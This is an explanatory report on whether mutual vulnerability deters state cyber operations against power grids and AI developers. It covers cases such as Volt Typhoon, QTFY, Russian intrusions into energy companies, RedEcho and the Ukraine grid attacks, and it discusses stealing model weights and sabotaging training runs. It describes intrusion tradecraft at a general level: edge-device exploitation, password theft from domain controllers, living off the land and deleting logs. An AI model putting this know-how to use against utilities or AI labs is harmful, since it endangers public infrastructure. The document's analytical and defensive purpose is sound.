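# Mutual Vulnerability and Deterrence in State Cyber Operations Against AI Labs and Power Grids

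## Cyber operations, power grids, AI developers and deterrence: the basics

Governments routinely break into computer networks in other countries, including those of electricity suppliers and AI developers, the companies and institutes that train advanced AI models. Usually the intruders only copy information. Sometimes they seem to be keeping a way in so that they can do damage later, and a few times they have cut off people's power. Rival states can do this to each other. If each can damage the other's power supply or AI industry, does that keep both from doing so?

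The argument that mutual vulnerability can deter state cyberattacks on AI labs and power grids borrows from nuclear strategy, where many strategists credit the fear of retaliation with keeping the superpowers from war. Whether it applies to cyber operations depends partly on technical facts, such as how much more an attacker must do to cause a blackout after stealing a password, and partly on what counts as an attack.

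### Espionage, pre-positioning and attack

News reports tend to call every kind of cyber operation an "attack". In a 2018 paper for CSIS, a Washington research institute, James Lewis wanted to reserve the word for violence or coercion with a political aim, which excludes spying and ordinary crime. At least three acts need separate names here. Espionage means copying information, such as emails, engineering drawings or trade secrets. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network to be able to disrupt it later. The best-known alleged case is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state. An attack causes damage by switching equipment off, wrecking it or destroying data.

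International law treats spying and attacking very differently. Brown (2015) writes in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack* that it has no rule against espionage as such, and that states mostly tolerate spying, perhaps expelling some diplomats. An attack may count as a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids. Pre-positioning fits neither category well. Brown does not regard it as aggression by itself, but thinks a victim could see it as the equivalent of planting explosives for later use.

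The three are fairly easy to tell apart in the physical world, since spies try to look like ordinary citizens and invading armies are recognizable as armies. Suppose a utility discovers that a stranger has had an administrator's account on its network for a year. The account lets the intruder read and copy files, but also delete them or do worse. The utility can't determine the intruder's purpose from the number of compromised machines, because spies and saboteurs both want as many as they can get. Signs of tampering don't reveal it either, because a spy may have to weaken the antivirus software or install a back door. Even an intruder who came only to read may later change plans or receive new orders. Brown concludes that espionage and warfare in cyberspace can be indistinguishable until the very end, when the operation either causes damage or doesn't.

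The victim has to guess the intruder's intent. According to an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, leaders may dismiss an intrusion as contingency planning, or they may read it as the prelude to an attack, in which case they might escalate or try to strike first. Their guess will probably depend on how far they trust the other state and how critical the network is. Scholars of international relations call this kind of trap a "security dilemma", in which one state's precautions frighten another into taking precautions of its own. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. He argues that states break into foreign networks partly to defend themselves, but that the software they use for spying can easily be used for attack. Scholars debated his account in a roundtable for ISSF, an online forum on international security.

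### How a power grid works

Electricity reaches a home in three stages. Power plants generate it, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and distribution lines deliver it to customers. Substations along the way change the voltage and direct the flow. The United States has more than 7,300 power plants and nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line serving 145 million customers, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016).

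Electricity supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. In North America, balancing authorities are responsible for matching them, and most of these are electric utilities that each manage one portion of the grid. A mismatch can cause a local blackout or a very large one. However, the grid has many alternative routes for power to flow, and losing one line or plant often causes no interruption. An attacker who wants to cause a large blackout therefore has to disable several components, or disable one when the grid is vulnerable.

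Staff in control rooms operate the grid remotely. They watch readings from distant equipment and send commands back, for example to open a circuit breaker, the switch that interrupts the current on a line. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US standards agency, gives an example of how losing this connection could lead to a blackout. A control room loses its radio link to part of the transmission system. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance spreads and cuts power to a wide area, including the water treatment works and pipelines that need electricity to run.

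### Why the office network is not the control room

The computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, turbines and pumps are called operational technology, or OT. A controller compares a sensor's measurement with a target, and an actuator (a valve, motor or breaker) responds to any difference. Office IT is everything else, such as email, billing and payroll. NIST advises companies to keep the two apart, with a buffer zone between the networks so that traffic never passes directly from one to the other, and with separate accounts and logins for each. If a company follows this advice, a password stolen from the billing department won't work on the control room's computers.

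An intruder who gets across still has most of the work to do. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divided an attack on industrial equipment into two stages. Stage 1 is the break-in and the exploration of the network, and looks just like espionage. It often happens largely on office systems, because companies keep many of the documents describing their plant there. In Stage 2 the attackers use what they have learned to build a tool for one installation, test it on similar or identical equipment (which they may have to buy), and only then deliver it. Months may pass between the stages, and the victim will see very little of the building and testing, since it happens elsewhere. Disabling a control system is much easier than making machinery do something harmful in a planned and predictable way.

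Assante and Lee also describe how a spy could accidentally crash fragile control equipment just by scanning the network to find out what is on it. The owner's government could easily mistake the resulting outage for a deliberate attack.

The strength of the barrier between IT and OT in practice is disputed. *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes early control systems as isolated machines that were not connected to the internet or to business networks. Utilities have since added remote access, which makes maintenance easier but also gives intruders a way in. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, which summarises the 2026 annual review by the security company Dragos, reports that many industrial sites place remote-access equipment so close to the production network that attackers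 can go from breaching the office network to disrupting operations with limited resistance. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* adds that intruders can disrupt a utility's operations without reaching the devices that control the grid.

Dragos sells protection for these systems, so its claims warrant some skepticism, but GAO has no such commercial interest and saw the same trend. Sai Molige of Forescout, another security vendor, told the British radio station LBC that getting into a corporate network does not automatically let an attacker manipulate physical systems. His statement is more believable because security vendors have little commercial reason to play down the danger. The barrier seems to be high at some companies and low at others. GAO also found that the scale of the damage that attacks on local distribution systems could do was not well understood. NIST recommends designing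 OT so that operators can run the process by hand when the automation fails.

### What an AI developer has to lose

The most obvious target for theft is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of all its spending on computing, data and research for the model. A thief gets the model without paying for that work. Running it takes only some computing power and the model's basic design, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. None of the developer's restrictions or monitoring would apply to the copy. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing the transfer. RAND built a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, that rates a developer's security by how capable a thief it can keep out.

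Research secrets are smaller and harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. For language models between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a method that puts its owner two years ahead cuts the computing needed roughly eightfold. Yet the method may be simple enough to explain over dinner. It is also spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, so a company can't secure it all in one place.

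Stealing a model's weights leaves the developer's copy intact, so a state that wants to slow a rival down rather than catch up with it would target training runs, the long computations that produce the weights. An attacker could halt a run, or try to corrupt it secretly so that the developer spends months on a bad model. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers, relies on the threat of such sabotage.

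Training runs need enormous computing centres, which are hard to hide. The largest that the research group Epoch AI tracks, a site in New Carlisle that Amazon and Anthropic share, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing capacity in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, though comparing the site's maximum with the city's average slightly overstates the difference. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The developer often doesn't own the building. OpenAI, for instance, rents its computing, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's notes on who uses AI chips. An operation against one developer may therefore have to go through another company's network, and could also hit that company's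 other customers.

AI developers also depend on power grids. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres' worldwide electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of global demand. Some American developers are building gas plants on site because grid connections take so long, but most data centre operators still prefer the grid. A long blackout could therefore stop AI work without anyone attacking an AI company's computers. In principle, a disruption at a data centre could also harm the grid. An AI data centre's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, and operators install batteries to smooth this out. If a site that uses as much power as a city suddenly disconnected, the balancing authority would have to deal with a surplus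 immediately. The IEA also notes that data centres have already been attacked in conflict zones.

### Deterrence and attribution

Deterrence means discouraging someone from doing something they could otherwise do. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate, for example by answering a blackout with hacking, sanctions or force. Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed. An attacker has little to gain from targeting a utility with well-separated networks and staff who can run the grid by hand. Denial can work even if the defender doesn't know who is attacking. The threat of punishment deters only if the attacker believes that the victim will work out who did it, has the means to retaliate, and would do so.

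In the nuclear model, each side deters the other by threatening punishment. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still have enough nuclear weapons left to destroy the other. Neither could start a nuclear war without expecting its own destruction, a situation known as mutual assured destruction.

An article on AI and nuclear strategy from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes the survival of nuclear retaliatory forces as one of the main requirements for deterrence. It argues that the analogy may not fully extend to advanced AI, partly because rivals could observe each other's nuclear progress. American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces after the first Soviet test, but no similar evidence would reveal how far a rival's AI had advanced.

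Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating mutual vulnerability and mutual deterrence as the same thing. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can seriously damage the other and neither can fully prevent it. Mutual deterrence means that each side holds back because it fears the other's response. States can be vulnerable to each other without being deterred. A government might expect its rival to be too cautious to retaliate, expect never to be identified, or think that war is coming anyway and prefer to strike first. Restraint between vulnerable states also doesn't prove that deterrence is working. If two such states leave each other's grids alone for ten years, they may fear retaliation, or they may simply have had nothing to gain from an attack.

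Punishment depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose behalf. The second is often harder to establish. ASIS International's *Connecting the Dots* relates that Dragos has reported links since 2022 between three state groups and six groups of "hacktivists" (supposedly independent political hackers), with shared infrastructure and intelligence. A government behind such a group can deny involvement. Officials often hedge their findings for reasons like this. For example, when GAO mentioned a large breach of US government networks discovered in December 2020, it repeated the intelligence agencies' wording, "likely of Russian origin".

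### How far to trust the evidence

Almost everything the public knows about these operations comes from parties with a stake in the matter. Court records and government advisories deserve the most weight because named institutions vouch for them and they tend to give details that others can check. Advisories signed by several countries deserve even more. But an indictment is only an allegation. When US prosecutors charged five members of the Chinese military in 2014 with stealing trade secrets from American companies, they were also, as Brown observes, advancing a US position that economic spying is worse than traditional spying. Governments choose which cases to publicise and when, and withhold whatever would expose their sources.

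Reports by companies come next. Security firms can see inside their customers' networks, and the good ones publish their evidence. In 2013, a year before those indictments, Mandiant published a report tying the Chinese military to economic espionage. But security firms also sell protection, and they do better when customers are worried. AI developers have reason to keep quiet about their own breaches and to publicize the misdeeds of foreign competitors, especially while their governments are deciding how to treat those competitors.

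Anonymous officials quoted in the press rank lower as sources, and several outlets quoting the same official count as one source. Sometimes a secret operation becomes public only through such officials, and a careful newspaper will have tested what they said. But readers can't judge how much an official knew, or whether the official wanted to inform the public, win a budget fight or warn a rival.

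An accusation by a rival state is the weakest kind of evidence on its own, particularly if that state has just been accused itself and wants to change the subject. Such accusations are still worth considering because the United States and its allies publish a great deal about Chinese and Russian hacking but very little about their own. A Chinese or Russian statement may therefore be the only public evidence of a US or allied operation against either country. It is more credible when it includes technical details that outsiders can examine, or when leaked documents or former officials from the accused country support it.

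## How states enter power grids and keep access

Most of what the public knows about pre-positioning in power grids comes from the Volt Typhoon case. Microsoft disclosed the group in May 2023, and on 24 May the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint advisory about its activity, according to a Justice Department affidavit. At the time, Microsoft believed the hackers wanted to spy and stay hidden for as long as possible. It had only moderate confidence that they were also developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

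By February 2024 the American agencies were much more certain. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. Some were in Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. The agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were establishing themselves in office networks so they could reach and disrupt OT in a major crisis or war.

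### Getting in

Before they break into a network, Volt Typhoon's hackers find out what equipment the target uses, who its administrators are and how its staff normally behave. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd.

They then break into an edge device, a router, firewall or remote-access gateway between the organisation's network and the internet. Edge devices have to accept connections from outside, so anyone can try to break into them. The hackers often use a publicly known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed, though CISA and its partners say the hackers are also good at finding new ones.

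The Volt Typhoon hackers hide their location by sending their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers. On 31 January 2024, the US government announced that the FBI had acted against this relay network. Most of the routers were old models that their manufacturers no longer repaired, according to ASIS International's *FBI: Nation-State Efforts to Damage Critical Infrastructure Disrupted*. Rosenzweig (2024), in *Volt Typhoon and the Disruption of the U.S. Cyber Strategy*, explains that a court let the FBI delete the malware from private routers even without their owners' knowledge. This took away routers the hackers had used to hide, but it didn't cancel any passwords they had already stolen from utilities.

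Some intruders get their access from other groups. Dragos (2026) linked a newly identified group, which it calls SYLVANITE, to Volt Typhoon. According to SecurityBrief US, SYLVANITE breaks in through vulnerable devices and hands the access to Voltzite, Dragos' name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. Dragos found SYLVANITE while responding to incidents at American electric and water utilities.

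A state could also enter a grid through a supplier's equipment. Miller (2025) testified to a US congressional commission that roughly 10–15% of the high-voltage transformers operating in the country came directly from China. He also cited a study sponsored by the Energy Department, which found critical Chinese-made components in over 90% of the large batteries connected to the American grid. Many such components accept remote software updates, and a hostile update could let an intruder into OT without crossing the office network. However, the presence of Chinese-made parts doesn't show that the Chinese state can control them or has tried to.

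An intruder who has just broken into an edge device controls one machine at the border of the office network. They might be able to cut off remote access for staff, but they still need passwords, a route to the control equipment, and knowledge of what to do once they reach it to cause a power outage.

### Becoming an employee

Volt Typhoon's hackers next target the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's login. It holds a database of every account name with a scrambled version of its password. The hackers obtain an administrator's password, copy the database and probably unscramble the passwords on their own computers, where no one can see them do it. They can then log in as almost anybody.

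From then on, the hackers mostly use the victim's own administrative software, typing commands by hand. This technique, called living off the land, leaves defenders little to find because each step looks like something an administrator might do. The hackers also delete selected logs.

According to CISA, Volt Typhoon rarely uses malware once inside a network and relies mainly on valid accounts to stay there. Commentators, including Rosenzweig, often describe the group instead as planting malicious software that waits for a signal. Access that depends on accounts is easier to lose, because a password stops working when somebody changes it, while planted software might still work years later with no further attention. The agencies therefore tell victims to assume that the hackers have every account, and to reset them all.

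At this stage the intruder largely controls the office network, and could wipe the billing system or lock staff out of their email. That would hurt the company and might slow repairs, but electricity would normally keep flowing. The stolen passwords shouldn't work in a control room that has separate accounts, but not every victim had set these up. The agencies found OT machines on the same login system as the office, and in some cases the stolen database let the hackers into them.

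### Mapping and waiting

With an administrator's account, the hackers can look for documents about the plant. In one case they collected diagrams and manuals for the control system, the relays that detect faults and open breakers, and the switchgear that contains the breakers. The agencies believe Volt Typhoon mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later.

Once they have access, the hackers do very little. In some networks they had kept access for at least five years. They returned to the same victims repeatedly, apparently to check that the passwords still worked and to take new ones. They probably copied the login database from three of one victim's servers over four years, and they copied another victim's database twice in nine months.

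Keeping this access takes continual work. Staff leave, and utilities replace their servers and rearrange their networks, so a network map from 2019 may be wrong by 2024. A state that wants to be able to disrupt 200 utilities on a particular day has to revisit all 200 regularly, and it risks being caught each time.

After years of access, an intruder may have current passwords and a good plan of the substation but still lack the second stage that Assante and Lee described, a tool built and tested for that one installation. Investigators can't tell from the victim's network whether the intruder has such a tool.

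### A small utility in Massachusetts

In November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI called Nick Lawler, general manager of the utility that supplies electricity to Littleton and Boxborough, Massachusetts. He told Lawler that the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon and asked him to click on a link in his personal email. Lawler suspected a scam. He called the local FBI office to check but still had doubts until federal agents arrived the following Monday, according to the American Public Power Association.

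Littleton was already installing monitoring equipment from Dragos, and now hurried to finish. Dragos writes in its case study that its analysts found the intruders moving from computer to computer "close to" the utility's OT. Before the installation, the utility's IT and OT traffic ran over the same network, which NIST advises against. The utility removed the intruders and rearranged its network.

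SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the hackers had been inside since February 2023, for more than 300 days. At most about 290 days passed between the start of February and the discovery, when the FBI called, so the figure may include the time it took to get them out.

Dragos told SecurityWeek that the hackers collected data on OT systems and were "aiming to exfiltrate" operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. It is unclear from that wording how much they took. The compromised information included no sensitive customer data. In other intrusions, Dragos said, the group stole maps of energy systems, which could help an attacker choose targets.

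Accounts also differ on how far the hackers got. Miller told the commission that they had infiltrated the utility's OT, while the CBS programme 60 Minutes (2025) reported that they were caught before gaining operational control. Dragos worked on the case and has a commercial interest in making such intrusions sound alarming, so its more modest phrase, "close to", is probably the most accurate description. Nobody reported an interruption to the supply.

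It is unclear why hackers targeted Littleton. The town has about 10,000 people and is not a major supplier to the federal government or to a military base, as CBS News pointed out. CISA and its partners note that some victims are small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones or to important places, and Miller thinks hackers use small utilities to reach larger targets. Alternatively, the hackers may have broken into whichever utilities they could, starting with those whose edge devices were out of date.

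### How many control systems have they reached?

The February 2024 advisory confirms one case in which Volt Typhoon moved into a control system and was in a position to move to a second. The agencies didn't name the victim or its industry, so the only officially confirmed entry into OT may not have been at an electricity company.

At one water utility the agencies described, the hackers spent nine months moving between servers. One server was adjacent to the OT network and held saved connection settings for water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, and the hackers looked through them. The agencies concluded that the hackers "potentially" had access to those systems, but reported no connection to any of them. Elsewhere, the hackers tried to log in to OT equipment with the manufacturers' default passwords, which owners often forget to change.

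CSO Online (2026) reports that Dragos later saw Voltzite manipulating engineering workstations inside US energy and pipeline networks to find out what conditions would make a process shut down. Engineers use these workstations to program the controllers. Other state-linked groups copied configuration and alarm files in 2025, according to Help Net Security.

If Dragos is right, these intruders have got much further than the ones in Littleton. Industrial plants shut themselves down when temperatures, pressures or voltages leave their safe range, so an intruder who knows the limits might be able to trigger a shutdown without building special malware. Dragos now places Voltzite in the second stage of an industrial attack, and its reference to "networks" in the plural implies more than one site. This is one company's finding about operators it hasn't identified.

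A national blackout would take far more than full control of one workstation. The attacker would need that control at several workstations, all working on the same day, and operators who couldn't recover by hand. A local outage would take much less.

The true number could be higher than any published figure. Dragos estimates that fewer than one in ten OT networks have monitoring that could detect this activity, though the company sells such monitoring. The chair of a 2024 U.S. House hearing said in opening remarks that the full extent of the campaign was unknown, partly because the hackers had designed it to avoid detection.

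Officials also disagree about whether the hackers are still there. Kristina Walter of the NSA told a conference in July 2025 that the group had failed to persist in American infrastructure, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*. Five months later, Zachary Tudor of the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory told a House subcommittee that America's adversaries were "already embedded in our systems". The Washington Times (2025) opened its report on that hearing by saying that China had penetrated networks used to control the grid. In the testimony it quotes, Tudor was less specific, saying that the operations target both office and control networks and that Volt Typhoon had infiltrated utilities.

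Both officials could be partly right. The NSA and FBI may have evicted the hackers from the networks the agencies knew about, and the hackers may then have broken into others. Dragos' observations from 2025 fit this explanation better than the claim that the campaign had ended. Walter's agency also had a success to advertise, and the witnesses at the hearing wanted Congress to do more.

Michael Ball, who runs the centre through which North American electricity companies share information about threats, testified at the hearing that no loss of electricity had been linked to a cyberattack. He must have meant in North America, because hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine. Ball still thought that the scale and persistence of the Chinese campaigns supported the view that China wants to hold infrastructure at risk. Another witness, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, said that federal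 cybersecurity oversight covers only 10–20% of the electricity system. It probably doesn't cover a small local utility like Littleton's.

### The group that American authorities disrupted in August 2026

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains used by a different group, QTFY. It accused a Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, of employing the hackers. The hackers had built QScan, which searched the internet for vulnerable devices and broke into them, and QTRouter, which disguised their location by passing their traffic through hijacked household gadgets and rented servers. QScan processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024.

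The attribution looks fairly strong, though it is still an allegation that no court has tested. The Bureau's summary of the FBI's affidavit describes a seven-year investigation that began with two attempts to break into a NASA server. Agents traced the server rentals to a set of Google accounts, and the payments for domain names to Chinese bank cards and addresses. They also found payments to the company from the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, which helps to show whom the hackers worked for.

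American officials counted organizations as victims of QTFY even when attempts to break into them had failed. The Justice Department's list of victims includes NASA and the US Senate. According to the affidavit, the 2019 attempts on NASA failed, as The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* notes despite its headline. The March 2026 attempt on the Senate also failed. The Record reported that the affidavit listed power companies among the victims, and such news reports gave the impression that QTFY had broken into American power companies, but being listed as a victim doesn't establish that a company was breached.

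*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, NSA and CNMF (a US military cyber unit), includes a timeline of the group's activity. In May 2024 the hackers scanned American power and telecommunications companies for a flaw in a widely used security gateway. In the same campaign they stole data from over 300 organisations around the world. The agencies mention defence contractors, financial institutions and universities among the victims, but no power company. In March 2025 the hackers scanned one US power company and failed to get in. The timeline doesn't show a successful break-in at a power company, but it can't rule one out because it covers only a sample of the group's activity.

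The hackers tried and failed to breach the Energy Department in 2018. In September 2024, they used previously unknown flaws to enter three of its laboratories. These laboratories do research and don't run the grid. Some of the department's laboratories study how to protect the grid, which would interest a saboteur, but the authorities haven't said which three were breached or what the hackers saw.

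In 2021 QTFY installed remote-access software on systems in Taiwan's energy sector. This is the only case in the timeline where the group clearly gained lasting access to an energy network. The agencies don't say whether the systems were office computers or OT.

Black Lotus Labs, a security team that had tracked the group for years and helped the FBI, considered the campaign ordinary spying. Damon Rouse, an engineer on the team, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was a "classic espionage campaign" and that the team had seen nothing destructive. Lumen, which owns Black Lotus Labs, said the hackers especially favored academic targets, according to The Hacker News (2026). The evidence about American power companies fits this reading, since scanning the whole internet for one flaw will find power companies along with other organizations.

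However, QTFY sold access to others, and its customers' intentions may matter more than its own. A contractor that finds and sells a way into a utility's systems might never learn whether the buyer wanted to read files or cut the power. One of QTFY's business partners bid in June 2025 for projects at a Chinese military university on finding vulnerabilities in power systems, according to the FBI, NSA and CNMF. Such research could be for defence or attack.

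### Russian hackers in American energy companies

China wasn't the first state to do this. In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published an alert accusing the Russian government of targeting American energy companies and other infrastructure since at least March 2016. The Russians often began by breaking into small suppliers with weaker security, then used those firms' websites and email accounts to trick the real target's staff into giving up passwords.

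The later stages were much the same as Volt Typhoon's. The Russians explored the office networks, moved between machines and copied information about control systems. In several cases they reached office computers that held data from power plants' control systems, and they took the settings needed to connect to such systems.

The Justice Department unsealed two related indictments in March 2022. One charged three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with hacking energy companies between 2012 and 2017. In the early years they hid malware in software updates from makers of industrial equipment, infecting more than 17,000 devices in the United States and abroad, including controllers at power and energy companies. Later they sent deceptive emails to more than 3,300 people at over 500 organisations. The emails got them into the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas,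 which was not directly connected to the control equipment. The other indictment charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute over an attack on the safety systems of a refinery outside the United States and a failed attempt to hack an American company that ran similar refineries.

The prosecutors argued that the FSB's access would have let Russia damage the systems at a time of its choosing. Like the claim about Volt Typhoon, this concerns what the hackers could have done. The Russian campaign went further in one respect because the infected updates put malware directly onto industrial controllers.

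In July 2018 a Homeland Security official was quoted as saying that the Russians could have "thrown switches" at American utilities, in a campaign with hundreds of victims. The department later corrected the exaggeration, explaining that hundreds of organisations had been targets, but that the Russians had reached the control system of only one very small generator, whose loss wouldn't have affected the wider grid. People who repeat these numbers tend to merge the companies that hackers tried to enter, the companies they entered, and the companies where they reached the controls, which are always the smallest group.

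### RedEcho and the Mumbai blackout

In February 2021 the security company Recorded Future reported that a Chinese-linked group it named RedEcho had targeted ten organisations in India's power sector and two seaports. The ten included four of the five regional centres that balance supply and demand on the grid. Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought a deadly battle on the disputed border in June 2020, and Recorded Future saw the hacking increase around that time.

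Recorded Future inferred the intrusions from internet traffic between the Indian organisations and servers it associated with the hackers. This method can show that a network is probably infected, but not which machines are infected or how close they are to the controls. Recorded Future's analysts thought power companies offered little of value to economic spies, so they suspected pre-positioning.

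Mumbai had suffered a large blackout on 12 October 2020, and the *New York Times* raised the possibility that the hacking was connected to it. Recorded Future called the connection unproven. The home minister of Maharashtra, Mumbai's state, said a preliminary police report pointed to possible sabotage. India's power minister, R. K. Singh, denied this. He said investigators had attributed the outage to human error, and that hackers had attacked regional grid centres but their malware hadn't reached the systems that operate the grid. China denied involvement and called the accusation irresponsible.

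Singh had a motive to play the matter down, because a successful Chinese attack on India's financial capital would have embarrassed his government and put it under pressure to respond. But he admitted that hackers had attacked the grid centres, which he probably would not have done if he had wanted to hide everything. No one has published technical evidence that malware caused the blackout. Some people presumably linked the blackout to the infection of grid companies because the two happened within a few months of each other.

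The publicity doesn't seem to have stopped the intrusions. In April 2022 Recorded Future reported a new campaign against at least seven of India's state-level grid centres, near the disputed border in Ladakh.

### From access to intent

American agencies inferred that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption because, they argued, its targets and behaviour didn't fit ordinary espionage. They haven't published any orders, plans or intercepted messages that show this directly.

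Volt Typhoon's behaviour is stronger evidence than its choice of targets that it was preparing for disruption rather than spying. Spies who had everyone's password would normally keep reading the email, but Volt Typhoon's hackers took the passwords, explored, and went quiet. The documents they copied included diagrams of relays and switchgear. They also tried manufacturers' default passwords on OT equipment, which spies seldom need to operate. They may have been saving access for future spying, but a small water company will probably never have much information worth collecting.

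The intrusions in Guam and at the ports support the agencies' view, because both would matter to the US military in a war over Taiwan. The Littleton intrusion supports it less. If the hackers broke in wherever they found an outdated edge device, the list of victims partly reflects who was slow to install updates. Only the agencies have seen the whole list, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how selectively the hackers chose their targets.

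Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also signed the advisory, but their signatures add less support than they seem to, because the advisory attributes the "high confidence" to the American agencies alone. Canada thought the direct threat to its own infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to America's. Australia and New Zealand said only that theirs could be vulnerable to similar activity.

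China rejects the accusations. After the August 2026 seizures, its embassy in Washington said that it wasn't familiar with the details, that China opposes all cyberattacks, and that the United States uses the issue to "smear or discredit China", The Indian Express reported. In 2024 a Chinese state cybersecurity centre published reports claiming that Volt Typhoon was really a criminal ransomware gang, and that American agencies had invented the link to Beijing to win funding from Congress. The reports did little to explain why a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data and demands money, would stay silent for five years and ask for nothing. American officials reportedly took remarks by Chinese officials in Geneva as an indirect admission.

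Even if the agencies are right that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure, that doesn't mean China has decided to do so. Armed forces plan for many wars they would rather avoid, and the United States has reportedly sought similar access to its rivals' infrastructure. China may intend to use the access at the start of a war, to slow American forces on their way to Taiwan and distract the US government at home, or before a war, as a threat to keep the United States out.

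Rosenzweig concludes, mainly from the scope and scale of the Volt Typhoon intrusions, that China no longer finds large-scale disruption unthinkable. He rejects a milder explanation, that China wants the same kind of deterrent American strategists have relied on for years. Those strategists reasoned that China wouldn't cut power to New York because the United States could do the same to Beijing, and Volt Typhoon would give China a matching ability. But the scale of the intrusions doesn't show which explanation is right, because a state that wanted only to deter would also need access to many utilities, since it would expect to lose some of that access.

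The hackers' secrecy is a stronger reason to doubt that China was sending a signal. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, and these hackers deleted logs and avoided working at hours that would look suspicious. Beijing might have planned to reveal its access later. Victor Atkins and Markus Garlauskas, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggest that China could cause brief, limited outages in a crisis to show what it can do, and save larger attacks for a war. The same passwords would work for both, so Chinese leaders may not have had to choose between signaling and preparing for war.

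The distinction matters less now that the access is public. American leaders deciding whether to defend Taiwan would have to consider possible blackouts at home, whether or not Beijing meant them to discover the access.

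## What happened when states attacked power supplies

No one appears to have used Volt Typhoon's access to cut off electricity, so the evidence of what such access can do comes from other countries, mainly Ukraine. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, recommends measuring an outage's severity by both the customers and equipment affected and the time to full restoration.

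### Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. At one of them, Kyivoblenergo, they disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to E-ISAC and SANS, an American security training institute.

The hackers did much of this by hand. CISA reported that the companies' staff told American investigators that the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other and that several outsiders operated the breakers remotely. The investigators thought the hackers had probably studied the networks at length beforehand. The hackers had also broken into three other organisations, where operations continued as normal.

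The attackers also made repairs harder. According to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), lecture notes from a university in Munich, they flooded call centres with fake calls, wiped workstations, tampered with backup power supplies, and disabled the converters that connected the control rooms to the substations. Operators could no longer close the breakers from their desks.

Even so, the power was back within one to six hours. A breaker that a hacker has opened is undamaged, and someone standing next to it can close it. The Ukrainian companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers, so they hardly needed working computers to restore power. Repairing the computers took months. CISA found the companies still running "under constrained operations" after they had restored supply, which is consistent with control rooms being unable to see or operate much of the network.

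Manual operation needs switchgear that people can work by hand and enough staff who know how to operate it. A company that has automated its substations and laid off most of its field crews would probably take longer to recover from the same attack.

The attribution is strong. ESET, a Slovak security company, blames Sandworm, a group that most investigators identify as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russians over Sandworm's attacks, but none has stood trial.

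### Ukraine, 2016 and 2022

Sandworm attacked again in December 2016, at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Part of the capital, accounting for roughly a fifth of its electricity demand at the time, lost power for about an hour. In 2015 the hackers had operated the controls themselves, but now they had malware called Industroyer, which could send commands to electrical equipment using the equipment's own industrial protocols. Eight months later, SANS and E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) still described Industroyer as the malware "reportedly" used in the attack, but later investigators have treated the connection as settled.

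A transmission substation is higher up the grid than the distribution networks attacked in 2015 and can serve far more people. The hackers had better tools and a more important target than in 2015, but the outage was shorter.

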